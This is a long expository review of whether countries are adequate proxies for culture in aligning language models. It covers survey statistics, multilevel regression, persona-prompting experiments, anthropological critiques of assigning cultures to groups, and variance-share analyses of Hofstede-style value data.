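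Measuring each of the 120 cells as precisely as the whole country is measured now would take 1,200 interviews per cell, or 144,000 in one country. The World Values Survey interviewed 93,728 people across all 64 of its countries in its 2017 to 2022 round, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

Researchers who use finer groups have repeatedly run into this limit. Tan and colleagues included a subgroup's results for a question only if at least 30 of its members had answered, which still leaves a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Of the 21 possible combinations of their three ethnic groups and seven religious categories, 8 had enough people. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) set the minimum at 10 people when using survey data to train a model. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had data on gender, age, race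 and education, which could form 144 full profiles, but never combined more than two attributes because the groups became too small.

Such cut-offs remove the smallest groups first, and small minorities are the people whom a national average already hides best.

The cost is a strong objection to combining every attribute, but much less of an objection to replacing the country with a single other attribute. A survey of 1,200 people can describe five equal-sized regions with a margin of error of about 6 points for each. Combining attributes also requires fewer groups than the full count of combinations suggests, because some combinations hardly exist. Nearly all Malay Singaporeans are Muslim, for instance, so a researcher loses little by having no figure for Malay Buddhists. But people who argue that memberships overlap are arguing for combining attributes, so they can't settle for one attribute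 without giving up part of their case.

### Estimating small groups from the whole survey

A two-stage statistical method called *multilevel regression with poststratification* can reduce the number of interviews needed. Political scientists use it to estimate opinion in each American state from national polls that reached only a few people in the smaller states.

The regression stage replaces 120 separate percentages with a formula. If p is the share of a cell that says yes, a simple version is

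log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + region effect + religion effect + generation effect + town-or-country effect.

The model estimates one overall level and 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 effects. A respondent from the north helps to estimate the northern effect whatever their religion or age, so each effect is based on hundreds of people instead of ten. The model is *multilevel* because it also estimates how much regions typically differ and uses this to moderate extreme results from regions with few respondents.

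A fuller version lets each cell depart somewhat from the formula. The estimate for a cell is then roughly a compromise:

estimate = w × (the cell's own survey figure) + (1 − w) × (the formula's prediction), where w = n / (n + V/T).

n is the number of respondents in the cell, V is the variance of individual answers within it, and T is the variance of cells' true values around the formula's predictions. If 8 of the 10 people in a cell say yes, the formula predicts 50%, V is 0.25 and T is 0.02, then w is 10 / 22.5 = 0.44 and the estimate is about 63%. With 100 respondents and the same 80%, w would be 0.89 and the estimate about 77%.

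Poststratification then averages the cell estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population. If the estimates for one religion are 40% in towns and 60% in the countryside, and census data show that three quarters of its members live in the countryside, the figure for the religion is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 60% = 55%. An unweighted survey with equal numbers from both places would have given 50%.

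The method makes assumptions that may fail for cultural groups. The simple formula assumes that living in the countryside shifts opinion by the same amount in every religion. Researchers can add terms for exceptions, but each term needs its own data. The method also assumes that the people interviewed in a cell resemble the others in it, which is doubtful where a minority distrusts interviewers. Finally, it needs a population count for every cell, but France's census, for example, does not ask about religion or ethnicity.

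The compromise can also hide real differences. If the true figure for the cell in the example is 80%, the estimate of 63% is 17 points too low. The method works well when a group's views are close to what the separate effects of its region, religion and age would predict when added together. But it makes a small community whose views differ sharply from that prediction look more typical than it is, and these are the communities that critics of the country proxy have in mind.

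### Whether models follow combined labels

Even a perfect survey would show only what a group thinks. The model must also change its answers in the right direction when a prompt names the group, and recent tests have had mixed results.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 downloadable models on how polite, intimate or offensive a short text is. Men and women of different ages, races and levels of education had rated the same texts on a five-point scale. The researchers compared a model's spread of ratings with each group's, first without a profile and then with a prompt that described the rater by one or two attributes. The similarity score was

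s = 1 − D / 4,

where D is the average number of steps along the scale that probability must move to turn one spread into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

Profiles improved the match for every group in *base* models, which have learned only to continue text. In models further trained to follow instructions, like those people normally chat with, profiles improved the match for white people and men but worsened it for women and for Asian and Black people. Combining attributes did not fix this. On offensiveness, the profile of a Black person lowered the score by 0.074 and that of a Black woman by 0.087, the largest loss in the study. In terms of D, a drop of 0.087 is like moving about a third of the probability one step in the wrong direction. Larger models responded to profiles no better than smaller ones.

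The models seem to have reacted to a stereotype about the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than raters in general, but the profile of a Black person raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's, yet the profile of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The human figures rest on only about six ratings per text, but the researchers found the same pattern with a second measure.

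Describing people by more attributes seems to have only a small effect. Luo and colleagues described people in 14 countries by up to four attributes: gender, education, marital status, and whether they live in a town or the countryside. All the methods they tried matched the survey less well with four attributes than with one. For Llama 3.1 8B without extra training, the average score was 81.25 with one attribute, 81.29 with two and 80.99 with three. Part of the decline could come from the survey, since its figures for narrower groups are noisier, so even an ideal model would match them less closely.

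Their own method trains the model on pairs of profiles that differ in one attribute, such as a rural and an urban man with the same education and marital status, so that its answers change with that attribute as survey answers do. It raised the score to 85.87 with one attribute and held it at 85.80 with two.

Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 named a Singaporean subgroup's most common answer 57.4% of the time. This is limited evidence that the model can tell subgroups apart, because a model that ignored the profile and always gave the most common national answer would be right wherever the subgroups agree. They then trained smaller models on 50 subgroups and tested them on 48 combinations left out of the training, such as an ethnic group crossed with a religion. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.4%, so models can learn something about combinations from their parts. But the smaller models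 were already better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans, and training widened the gap between subgroups on a measure of how far off each answer is.

The most favourable results come from Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave six models five facts about each respondent to American and German surveys and asked the models to predict that person's answer to another question. Combined, the predictions matched the population better than the same models' answers without facts about respondents, especially on questions that divided people. Facts that correlated most closely with the question in the survey data worked better than those the model picked as important.

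Two features of this study limit its support for the case for other groups. The five facts could be attitudes or habits as well as attributes such as age, so the gain may have little to do with group membership. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) goes further and builds its simulated people from individual positions on values instead of national labels. Fröhling and colleagues also scored the models on the whole population's answers, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the invented country with its north and south. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the model got any one group right.

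Some attributes may have little effect on how a model simulates people. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that simulated people stayed distinct when described by some attributes, such as education in a set of opinion questions, but became much alike when described by income or political identity. If that holds more widely, class will be harder to simulate than other groups, since income is one of its usual markers.

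Models did no better at imitating groups defined by both profession and country. Bui and colleagues asked 348 medical professionals, language technology researchers and anthropologists in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Anthropologists generally favoured adapting it. Medical professionals were divided: the Americans leaned slightly towards adaptation, while the Germans and Spaniards did not. Models told to answer as, for example, a Spanish doctor missed these national differences and overstated how many doctors and language technology researchers want identical answers. The human groups had between 17 and 60 members, so the smaller differences between them are also uncertain.

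Most of these tests used models of modest size, well behind the best now available, and a newer model might follow combined labels better. The prompt's wording also matters. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) got less stereotyped and more accurate answers when they presented the attributes as interview replies, or hinted at them with a name such as "Ms. Garcia", than when they wrote "You are a Hispanic woman".

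These failures are evidence against the assumption that a developer can serve a regional, religious or class group by adding its name to a prompt. They are not evidence against treating such groups as units of culture, because a group can have distinctive values that a model has never learned.

### Who draws the labels

Another objection is that labels for these groups may be as crude as country labels, because states and survey firms define them too. Singapore's "Indian" category includes Tamils, Punjabis and Malayalis, who have different languages and often different faiths. India's official category of Scheduled Castes covers more than a thousand castes. Occhipinti and colleagues could use only three racial categories, "Asian", "Black" and "White", because the others in their data had too few people.

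A survey's categories also limit which groups researchers can check. Lutz and colleagues asked models to describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. When they compared the models' opinions with those of real Americans, they could use only 8 of the 15 groups because the survey data had no categories for nonbinary or Middle Eastern people.

A crude label can still improve on a country label, though the objection is right that a label doesn't become accurate just by covering a smaller group. In the invented country from the first section, 90% of northerners and 30% of southerners say yes, and knowing which half a person comes from raises the share of correct guesses from 60% to 80%.

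Suppose now that the government's Northern Province contains 80% northerners and 20% southerners, and its Southern Province the reverse. The share saying yes is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

in the Northern Province and 42% in the Southern. Guessing yes for the one and no for the other is right 78% and 58% of the time, or 68% on average. The badly drawn provinces recover 8 of the 20 points that perfect ones would give. If the government had divided the country into east and west instead, with the same mix in each, the provinces would recover nothing, and the researcher would have paid for two samples to get the same figure twice.

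A new label is therefore justified for a given subject only if it improves predictions about people whose answers the researcher has not yet used. Many labels would help on some subjects but not others. Region, for example, helps predict answers about tofu pudding but probably not about osteoporosis.

A label that passes such a test can still be incomplete, and a finer one is always possible. Hershcovich and colleagues note that demographic attributes "only partially reflect culture" and describe a continuum that runs from treating all Spanish speakers as one group to representing each person separately. Smaller groups fit their members better but supply less data. To represent each person separately, a developer would need personal data about every user, which creates privacy risks.

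## The case against assigning cultures to groups at all

Researchers who replace the country with a region or a religion still assume that each person has a culture and shares it with a definable group. Some anthropologists and linguists reject this assumption, with arguments that predate chatbots by decades. They see culture as something people do in particular situations, so even a very detailed list of groups would fail to capture it.

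### Winks and stolen sheep

Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, takes an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy does it to make fun of the wink. A *thin description* records only the movement, which is the same in all three cases. A *thick description* explains what each boy was doing, which depends on whom he meant to reach and on a shared code that makes a closed eyelid a signal.

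Geertz, an American anthropologist, argued against colleagues who defined culture as whatever people must know or believe to behave acceptably in their society. By their definition, an anthropologist could write out a culture as a set of rules. Geertz answered that knowing how to wink isn't winking, and that hardly anyone would confuse a Beethoven quartet with the knowledge needed to play it. A quiz on national etiquette tests knowledge of rules, so by his argument a model could get full marks and still fail to tell a deliberate wink from an involuntary twitch.

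His longest example is a story he heard in Morocco in 1968 about events in 1912. Berber raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a system of trade pacts that the French had banned, custom entitled Cohen to several times the value of the stolen goods. With a French captain's unofficial permission, Cohen and his ally, a Berber sheikh, seized the flock of the raiders' tribe. The tribe accepted that it owed damages, and the two sides settled on 500 sheep. The French then accused Cohen of spying, jailed him and took the sheep. A list of Jewish, Berber and French customs would not have predicted this outcome, because the three parties misunderstood one another and each could have acted otherwise.

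Geertz objected to the idea that a culture is a set of rules, but he still wrote freely of Berber, Jewish and French culture. Later writers objected to assigning cultures to groups at all.

### Cultures without fixed places

Gupta and Ferguson (1992), in *Beyond "Culture"*, question the assumption that every culture has its own territory. They ask what "the culture" of farm workers is when the workers spend half of each year in Mexico and half in the United States. They argue that the idea of "subcultures" doesn't solve the problem, because it still treats cultures as separate and just arranges them under a dominant one. Akaliyski and colleagues use the idea this way when they describe subcultures as staying within a nation's orbit.

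Gupta and Ferguson also argue that differences between peoples often result from contact. Their main example is the !Kung of the Kalahari, whom one well-known study presented as among the last traditional gatherer-hunters, isolated until recent decades. The anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen showed that they had always dealt with their neighbours and had often kept cattle. Their apparent isolation was recent and came from two centuries of dispossession. A researcher who starts with a list of separate peoples and compares them would miss this history.

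But researchers can still measure a difference that has a history. Gupta and Ferguson themselves count immigration law among the ways states keep places unequal. If they are right, borders help produce differences between the people on either side, which is close to what defenders of the country proxy say.

*Methodological nationalism* is the habit of treating the nation-state as the natural container of social life. Wimmer and Glick Schiller (2003), in *Methodological Nationalism, the Social Sciences, and the Study of Migration*, a shorter version of an article from 2002, divide it into three forms:

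- *Ignoring* means leaving nationalism out of theories of modern society, as many of the founders of sociology did.
- *Naturalization* means taking it for granted that a country's borders are also the borders of a society, with one culture, one economy and one political system inside.
- *Territorial limitation* means studying a process only within one state's borders, for instance writing the history of French citizenship without the French colonies.

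Cultural prompting that names a country is a clear case of naturalization. Wimmer and Glick Schiller also explain that the habit lasts because governments produce almost all statistics, and they count their own populations.

This explains why researchers use countries, but it doesn't refute their findings. Although sampling country by country can hide a people that lives on both sides of a border, it can't by itself make the average Jordanian and the average Finn give different answers about religion.

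Wimmer and Glick Schiller are also wary of the alternatives. They write that scholars of migration often treat a diaspora as a united community with clear edges, which repeats the old mistake with a new group. Others make the opposite mistake and take the mobile migrant as the model for everyone, which Wimmer and Glick Schiller call *methodological fluidism*. Many people, including poor people and immigrants, still demand justice in the name of a nation.

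### Why lists of cultural facts teach stereotypes

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) applies this line of thought to language models. It reviews the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers on culture from 2022 to 2024. Nationality served as a proxy in 36% of the papers. In 40%, the researchers said they had covered too few cultures, and in 28% they said their proxy was too coarse to show differences within groups. The paper concludes that researchers know the field's problems but lack a theory of culture that would help solve them.

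They take their theory from linguists who study how people use language to show who they are. The central idea is *indexicality*, the process by which a way of speaking or acting comes to signal a kind of person. An American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" instead of "soda" gives a clue that they come from the Midwest, usually without meaning to. Once other people notice the habit and start to talk about it, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes cultural knowledge, a belief Americans hold about Midwesterners that can spread among people who have never met one.

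Zhou and colleagues apply this argument to datasets that researchers build by searching the web for statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". People write such statements only about habits they have noticed, often because the habit surprised them, as when a traveller posts about culture shock. The datasets therefore mainly record what the writers believe about other groups, and they leave out everything that nobody thinks to mention. In linguistics, a "stereotype" is a habit of speech that people openly comment on. By this definition, the entries that remain after a developer deletes the insulting ones are still stereotypes.

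Such beliefs can also persist after the facts change. People describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sports, an image that comes from the city's days as an industrial centre full of immigrant workers. Many residents now work in hospitals and universities. The same behaviour can mean different things with different people. In one study, Asian American high school students used a "foreign" way of speaking to help their immigrant parents understand them, and used it mockingly with classmates. A dataset that links this way of speaking to a group does not record what it means in either setting.

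The claim that these datasets can teach only stereotypes is too strong. Midwesterners do say "pop", and Zhou and colleagues accept that a widely held belief can be useful when it reflects a real habit. Their objection is also limited to statements people make about others, so it doesn't apply to the value surveys, in which people describe themselves. A Jordanian, for example, tells an interviewer how important God is in her own life.

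The argument does apply to the models, because they learn from web text regardless of which benchmark researchers use to score them. Two results from earlier sections fit it. The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested were most accurate at ranking societies on kissing and flirting, which travellers like to write about, and those that Occhipinti and colleagues tested exaggerated how easily texts offend women. Neither team tested whether indexicality was the cause, so these results are suggestive at most.

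### Localization for known users

Zhou and colleagues think that culturally competent models are a long way off, and that many projects don't need them. For example, a shopping program should not buy food that breaks the user's religious rules, and an image generator should show the local currency. They suggest calling such work *localization*, the software industry's term for adapting a product to the people who will use it.

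Localization requires developers to decide what the product is for, who will use it, and how it should behave. A recipe app might offer substitutes for ingredients, while a medical app might do better to assume nothing about a patient's culture. For a health chatbot, how much users know about medicine may matter more than their nationality, and is easier for developers to address.

Under this proposal, developers still sort people into groups, but they choose the groups for a stated purpose and can get them wrong in ways that users will notice. Sometimes the right group will be a country, for example when the task involves currencies, which are mostly national. The proposal is weakest for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their developers can't list the audience or the tasks in advance.

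### An anthropological audit of the benchmarks

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, sort benchmarks about culture by how they frame it. Culture as *knowledge* is a stock of facts about things like foods and holidays. Culture as *preference* is a set of shared attitudes, usually taken from surveys. Culture as *dynamics* is what people do in context, through conversation and stories. Culture as *bias* covers the stereotypes a model might repeat. Most prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference, while anthropologists mostly study the dynamics.

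They then check each benchmark for six faults. They mention 20 benchmarks in the text, but their table has 21 rows, and the counts below are out of 21.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|
| Material from websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| A few annotators (people who label the data) standing for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral questions reduced to survey scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
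| Countries treated as cultures | 6 |
| Majority votes treated as correct answers | 6 |
| Questions cut off from their social and historical context | 4 |

The six marked for treating countries as cultures are BLEnD, CDEval, CulturalAtlas, LLM-GLOBE, SeaExam and X-FACTR. Two of the specific complaints are about units larger than a country. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture". Treating the countries separately would improve both.

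The counts are only a rough guide. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the benchmarks by hand for close reading, so the table can't show how common each fault is in the field. Some of the marks are also hard to follow. NormAd tests etiquette in 75 countries but has no mark for using nation-states. In the text, AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes, for ignoring social history, but they don't mark it for missing context in the table.

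Their remedies are less radical than their theory. They describe culture as a shifting process that people perform, which makes it hard to say that a country has one. Yet they would keep the nation as "one layer among many", beside local, diasporic and transnational ties, because it remains useful for legal requirements and some comparisons. This concession is sensible, but it brings them close to the researchers who want to combine several groups, and they don't explain how to decide when the national layer matters.

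### Teaching models to notice and ask

*Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) argues that no developer can teach a model every culture, so the model should learn to cope with unfamiliar ones. It adapts a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two pairs of friends are stranded on two islands and take turns exchanging messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus listens until it can imitate the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in the friends' place. A third pair then arrives with its own shared past, and one of them asks to speak to the other.

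The octopus could refuse, which would deny service to the newcomers. It could bluff with the patterns it already has, as models do when they fabricate facts about cultures that are rare in their training data. It could go back to listening at fixed intervals, which Saha and colleagues compare to training models on new collections of cultural data, but newcomers can arrive at any time. Saha and colleagues prefer a fourth strategy, in which the octopus notices that the pattern has changed, keeps the conversation going and learns the new pattern from as few messages as possible.

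They call the corresponding ability in an AI system *meta-cultural competence*, and it has two parts. *Variational awareness* means that the model can identify which things differ between cultures and roughly how much. *Explication and negotiation* means that the system shows the user its assumptions and possible gaps in its knowledge, then gets the information it needs with few questions.

To measure variational awareness, they use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If p is the probability of each possible answer, then

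H = −Σ p log₂ p.

About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. When nobody has named a country, the uncertainty about the side of the road should therefore be

−(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) = 0.92.

Once the user names Kenya, where people drive on the left, it should fall to 0. The score for a question about one country is the size of the fall:

Δ = H(no country named) − H(country named).

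A positive score means the model becomes more certain when it is given the country. The demonstration in *Meta-Cultural Competence* used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and 25 questions about everyday life in each of five countries.

| Country | Average Δ | Share of questions where uncertainty fell | Share answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.023 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| India | −0.049 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
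| Iran | −0.293 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Kenya | −0.114 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| United States | 0.094 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

For every country, the model's uncertainty decreased on fewer than half of the questions. The scores vary so much from question to question that only Iran's average is clearly different from zero. The model did no worse on the facts about Iran than on those about China or India, so awareness and knowledge seem to be separate abilities, at least in this small test.

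A model scores higher on this measure when a country's name makes it more certain, whether or not its answer is right. That suits driving, where every country has one rule, but it is a weakness for questions about values. In the invented country from the first section, 60% of people say that grown children should take in their parents, which gives an entropy of 0.97. A good model should stay about that uncertain when given the country's name, and become more certain only when told that the user is from the north, where 90% agree and the entropy is 0.47. A high Δ for the country alone would be a sign of stereotyping. Saha and colleagues allow for a version that covers larger sets of countries, but it has the same bias towards certainty.

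They don't give up on groups either. They define a culture as any combination of demographic and semantic proxies, so dog lovers from Albuquerque can count as one. They also recommend using culture as a first guess about an unfamiliar user, to be revised as the conversation goes on. This is almost the same as the best defence of the country average, except that they would judge a model by how well it revises the guess.

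### What would count as failure

A researcher can run some tests without naming any group. In Jeripity Venkata's dilemma, for example, a married woman doesn't want to give up her career, although her family expects her to. A test could check whether the model's advice takes her stated wish seriously and asks about what she left out. The model would fail if it assumed views she hasn't expressed or overruled the ones she has. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that most existing studies can't detect this failure, because they compare a model's average with a group's average. A model could score well by giving everyone in the group the same values.

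Critics of group labels define failure in different ways. Zhou and colleagues say it depends on the product, so a shopping program fails if it buys forbidden food. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record disagreements and accept more than one correct answer. They would also observe how models handle competing norms in open-ended conversations. A model that presented a disputed custom as settled would presumably do badly, but they set no pass mark. Saha and colleagues would consider a model deficient if it didn't notice that an answer varies between cultures, or if it needed too many questions to find out. They leave open how to test a model's questioning.

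*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects that existing benchmarks define cultural alignment as resemblance to the benchmark, without explaining why the benchmark should be the standard. It proposes that developers first decide what a culturally aligned result would be. This demand is fair, and it applies equally to the anthropologists' own proposals.

Attempts to build richer tests have so far still assigned cultures to groups. *CURE* (2025) turns thick description into four kinds of scenario, in which models write free answers about what is fitting in a specific cultural context. Another language model scores the answers, and people check the scoring. Someone still has to name the context and decide what fits it. *CuBEs* (2026) places models in realistic cultural situations and looks for harmful behaviour, because earlier researchers found that what a model knows about a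 culture's values can conflict with how it acts. Its subtitle includes a warning about "culture-blind" model judges, which are a risk for any test that uses a model to judge answers.

Group labels are hardest to give up when the question is fairness. Suppose a model needs two questions to understand a typical Finnish user and six to understand a typical Jordanian one. If 90% of the users are Finnish, the average is

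0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4,

which looks like good service. Only someone who knows which users are Jordanian can see that they get much worse service. Saha and colleagues rest much of their case on such inequalities, so they need the labels too. An auditor can use them to compare results afterwards without ever showing them to the model.

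## How much do values differ between countries, and how much within them?

Defenders and critics of the country proxy both appeal to survey statistics, and often to the same ones. The most common is the between-country share. Its general formula is:

between-country share = B / (B + W).

B is the variance of the country averages, and W is the variance of people's answers around their own country's average.

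*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) argues that a country can stand for a culture only if its people have similar values and those values differ from the values of people in other countries. The share reflects both conditions, since it rises when the variation within countries (W) shrinks and when the variation between them (B) grows.

### Shares for individual people

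Hofstede himself reported that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the total variance in his IBM data, as McSweeney points out in *Fashion founded on a flaw*. Gerhart and Fang reanalysed the same data in 2005 and also found a small share, which Taras and colleagues give as 1 to 7% and McSweeney as about 2 to 4%. McSweeney also cites a 2002 review by Oyserman and colleagues of cross-national research on individualism, the value researchers have compared most often. In that review, country accounted for 1.2% of the variance in people's scores. By all these calculations, at least 93% of the variation is between people in the same country.

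Akaliyski and colleagues reply that much of the variation between individuals is random noise, which averaging removes. Hofstede's figure makes it possible to work out how much noise their argument needs. If the total variance is 1, then B is 0.042 and W is 0.958. If half of W were noise, removing it would leave a share of

0.042 / (0.042 + 0.479) = 0.08.

For countries to account for even half of the remaining variance, the within-country variance, W, would have to shrink to 0.042. About 96% of the variance among people in the same country would then have to be noise from slips, moods and misreadings. A person's answers in two interviews would be almost unrelated after subtracting the country's average. That is hard to believe for questions about work and authority, so noise can explain only part of countries' low share of the variance.

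The wording of the questions matters too. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, notes that Hofstede asked people about their own values and work, while the later GLOBE project asked managers to describe their society. People describing their society may report what they think is typical, or even a stereotype, so they are likely to agree more with others from the same country. If a high share of the variation in their answers is between countries, that could reflect a common image of each country instead of common values.

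### Averages from 558 studies

Taras and colleagues report a much higher share, about 20%. They collected 558 studies that had measured values with Hofstede's questionnaire or a compatible one. The respondents averaged 28.9 years of age and 14.1 years of education, so young and well-educated people are probably overrepresented.

Because the studies used different answer scales, the researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1, then standardized them so that each type of questionnaire had the same average and spread. They recorded each sample's country, average age, sex ratio, education, occupation and social class, and added figures on the country's wealth, freedom and other conditions at the time. The data came from 32 "countries and regions", some of which were groups of countries, such as the Arab countries or the Scandinavian countries.

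They then calculated how much of the variance lay between countries on four of Hofstede's dimensions. *Power distance* is how far people accept unequal power, and *individualism* is how far they prefer to act as individuals rather than as members of a group. *Masculinity* is a preference for success and competition over care and quality of life, and *uncertainty avoidance* is discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations. Between 16 and 21% of the variance was between countries, depending on the dimension.

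The same calculation with other groupings gave these results:

| Grouping | Number of groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 7 | About 50% of the variance in power distance; a larger share than country for individualism but a smaller one for masculinity |
| Social class | 5 | Similar to occupation, which largely determined how the researchers coded class |
| Education | 6 | Somewhat smaller shares than country for power distance and uncertainty avoidance |
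| Generation (decade of birth) | 6 | Somewhat smaller shares than country for power distance and uncertainty avoidance |
| Age | About 9 | Negligible differences between groups |
| Sex | 3 (mostly female, mixed, mostly male) | Negligible differences between groups |
| Economic freedom of the country | 6 | Close to 50% of the variance in power distance |
| Long-term unemployment in the country | 10 | Close to 50% of the variance in power distance |

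The result for occupation and power distance is the strongest evidence here for grouping people by something other than country. The seven categories run from workers and clerks to top managers, with two more for students. People who give orders plausibly see authority differently from people who take them.

On other dimensions, the case for occupation relies on a different statistic. Taras and colleagues argue that country had an unfair advantage, because 32 countries can fit the data more closely than seven occupations. They therefore also compare *F-statistics*, which allow for the number of groups. On masculinity, country accounts for 18.5% of the variance and occupation for 12.8%, but the F-statistic is 6.2 for country and 18.3 for occupation. Calculating F involves dividing the explained variance by the number of groups minus one. Occupation's 12.8% divided by 6 is 2.1 percentage points,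 while country's 18.5% divided by 31 is only 0.6. Occupation explains more variance per category, but country is still the better predictor of a sample's masculinity score. Gerhart says that using F to measure the size of an effect is incorrect.

The results for economic freedom and unemployment are harder to interpret, because these are properties of countries. If a country's level of freedom never changed, sorting samples by freedom would only merge countries into larger groups, and merging groups can't increase the variance between them. So there must be some other reason that freedom explained more of the variance than country did. Levels of freedom change from one decade to the next, some of the 32 "countries" contain several states with different levels, and figures on freedom may have been available for only some of the samples. Power distance has also been falling worldwide, which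 would favour any grouping that changes with time. These results are a good reason to attach a date to a country label (working in Spain was very different in 1975 and 2005), but they don't show that national conditions are unimportant.

Taras and colleagues also used *latent class analysis*, which finds the set of groups that best separates the samples, using all the attributes at once. For individualism, they found four groups, divided mainly by wealth. These ranged from poorer people in poorer countries, who were more collectivist, to richer people in richer countries, who were more individualist. The other dimensions needed seven or eight groups. Country was a significant predictor only for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, and its effect was weak. But the analysis also included each country's average income, so some of the difference between countries was counted as wealth.

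Researchers in one study of work values conclude that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They accept that the two lawyers would not be similarly alike in language, food or traditions, and that country may even be the best unit for studying those. Their data left out race and language, so they can't compare country with either as a way of grouping people.

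### Why 20% and 4.2% measure different things

Hofstede's calculation uses individual people as observations, while the calculation by Taras and colleagues uses sample averages. Averaging raises the between-country share, as in the earlier example of the towns.

In fact, it should have raised the share far more than it did. Suppose that the share is 0.042 for individuals, and that every study had surveyed 100 people chosen at random from a country's population. The variance of 0.958 among individuals would shrink to 0.958 / 100 = 0.0096, and the share for the sample averages would be

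0.042 / (0.042 + 0.0096) = 0.81.

Taras and colleagues found about 0.20. The difference arises because real studies rarely survey a random sample of a country's population. One surveys students, another factory workers and a third senior managers, in different decades and with different questionnaires. Their averages differ even within one country, and larger samples would not fix this.

This is a problem for the argument that averaging reveals the nation's influence. Akaliyski and colleagues averaged answers by town or region and found that nations accounted for most of the variation. But a town contains workers, managers and students, so averaging its residents' answers also removes the differences between those groups. When the averages come from groups as narrow as those in the 558 studies, most of the variation is within countries. Some of it may come from poor sampling or from questionnaires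 that don't quite match, and the study can't show how much. Even so, nations seem to account for most of the variation only when answers are averaged by place.

GLOBE surveyed 17,730 middle managers in 951 organizations in 62 countries, and one part of the survey asked them to describe how their own organization worked. From its published results, Gerhart calculates that country accounted for 23% of the variance in the organizations' averages, ranging from 9% for loyalty to the group to 39% for planning ahead. The national culture scores accounted for only about 6%. The other 17 percentage points could come from anything else that differs between countries, such as laws or markets, so a between-country share is an upper limit on the effect of national culture.

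| Calculation | One observation is | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|
| Oyserman and colleagues, individualism | A person | 1.2% |
| Hofstede, IBM survey | A person | 4.2% |
| Gerhart and Fang, IBM survey | A person | 1–7% |
| Taras and colleagues, four value dimensions | A sample's average | 16–21% |
| Gerhart, GLOBE survey of practices | An organization's average | 23% |

The 20% figure therefore does not correct Hofstede's 4.2%, and it does not show that country accounts for a fifth of the differences between chatbot users.

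### Accurate averages and weak predictions

A small share doesn't make national averages inaccurate. With 1,000 respondents per country and a share of 0.042, random sampling adds an error with a variance of 0.958 / 1,000 = 0.00096 to each average. *Reliability* is the part of the variance among measured averages that comes from real differences between countries. Here it is

0.042 / (0.042 + 0.00096) = 0.98.

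If researchers surveyed another 1,000 people in each country, they would get almost the same ranking of countries. National averages are stable and countries do differ, which gives some support to using countries as proxies for cultures.

The correlation between country and one person's answer is the square root of the share:

√0.042 = 0.20.

A critic would therefore be equally right to say that a person's country reveals little about their values. The large sample makes the estimate of the average more precise, but it doesn't reduce the variation among individuals.

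Suppose that answers follow a normal distribution, and that one country's average is one between-country standard deviation above the mean of all countries while another's is one below it. The two averages are 2 × √0.042 = 0.41 apart. The difference between one random person from each country varies around that gap with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.958) = 1.38. The gap is therefore 0.41 / 1.38 = 0.30 standard deviations, so the person from the country with the higher average has the higher score 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries had the same average.

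The table repeats these calculations for other shares. The last column shows how much the typical error (the standard deviation) falls when someone guesses a person's answer from their country's average instead of the average of all countries.

| Share | Reliability of an average of 1,000 people | Correlation with one person's answer | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher | Reduction in typical error |
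|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.924 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.6% |
| 0.042 | 0.978 | 0.20 | 62% | 2.1% |
| 0.070 | 0.987 | 0.26 | 65% | 3.6% |
| 0.200 | 0.996 | 0.45 | 76% | 10.6% |

The bottom row shows what a share of 0.20 would mean if it applied to individuals, which the 558 studies don't establish. Even then, the person from the lower-scoring country would score higher about one time in four.

Countries at the extremes differ more. If the between-country share of variance is 0.042, a random person from a country two standard deviations above the mean would score higher than a random person from a country two below it 72% of the time. These are roughly the highest and lowest of 30 countries. The share is an average over many questions, so on some of them a person's country will predict their answer much better than these figures suggest.

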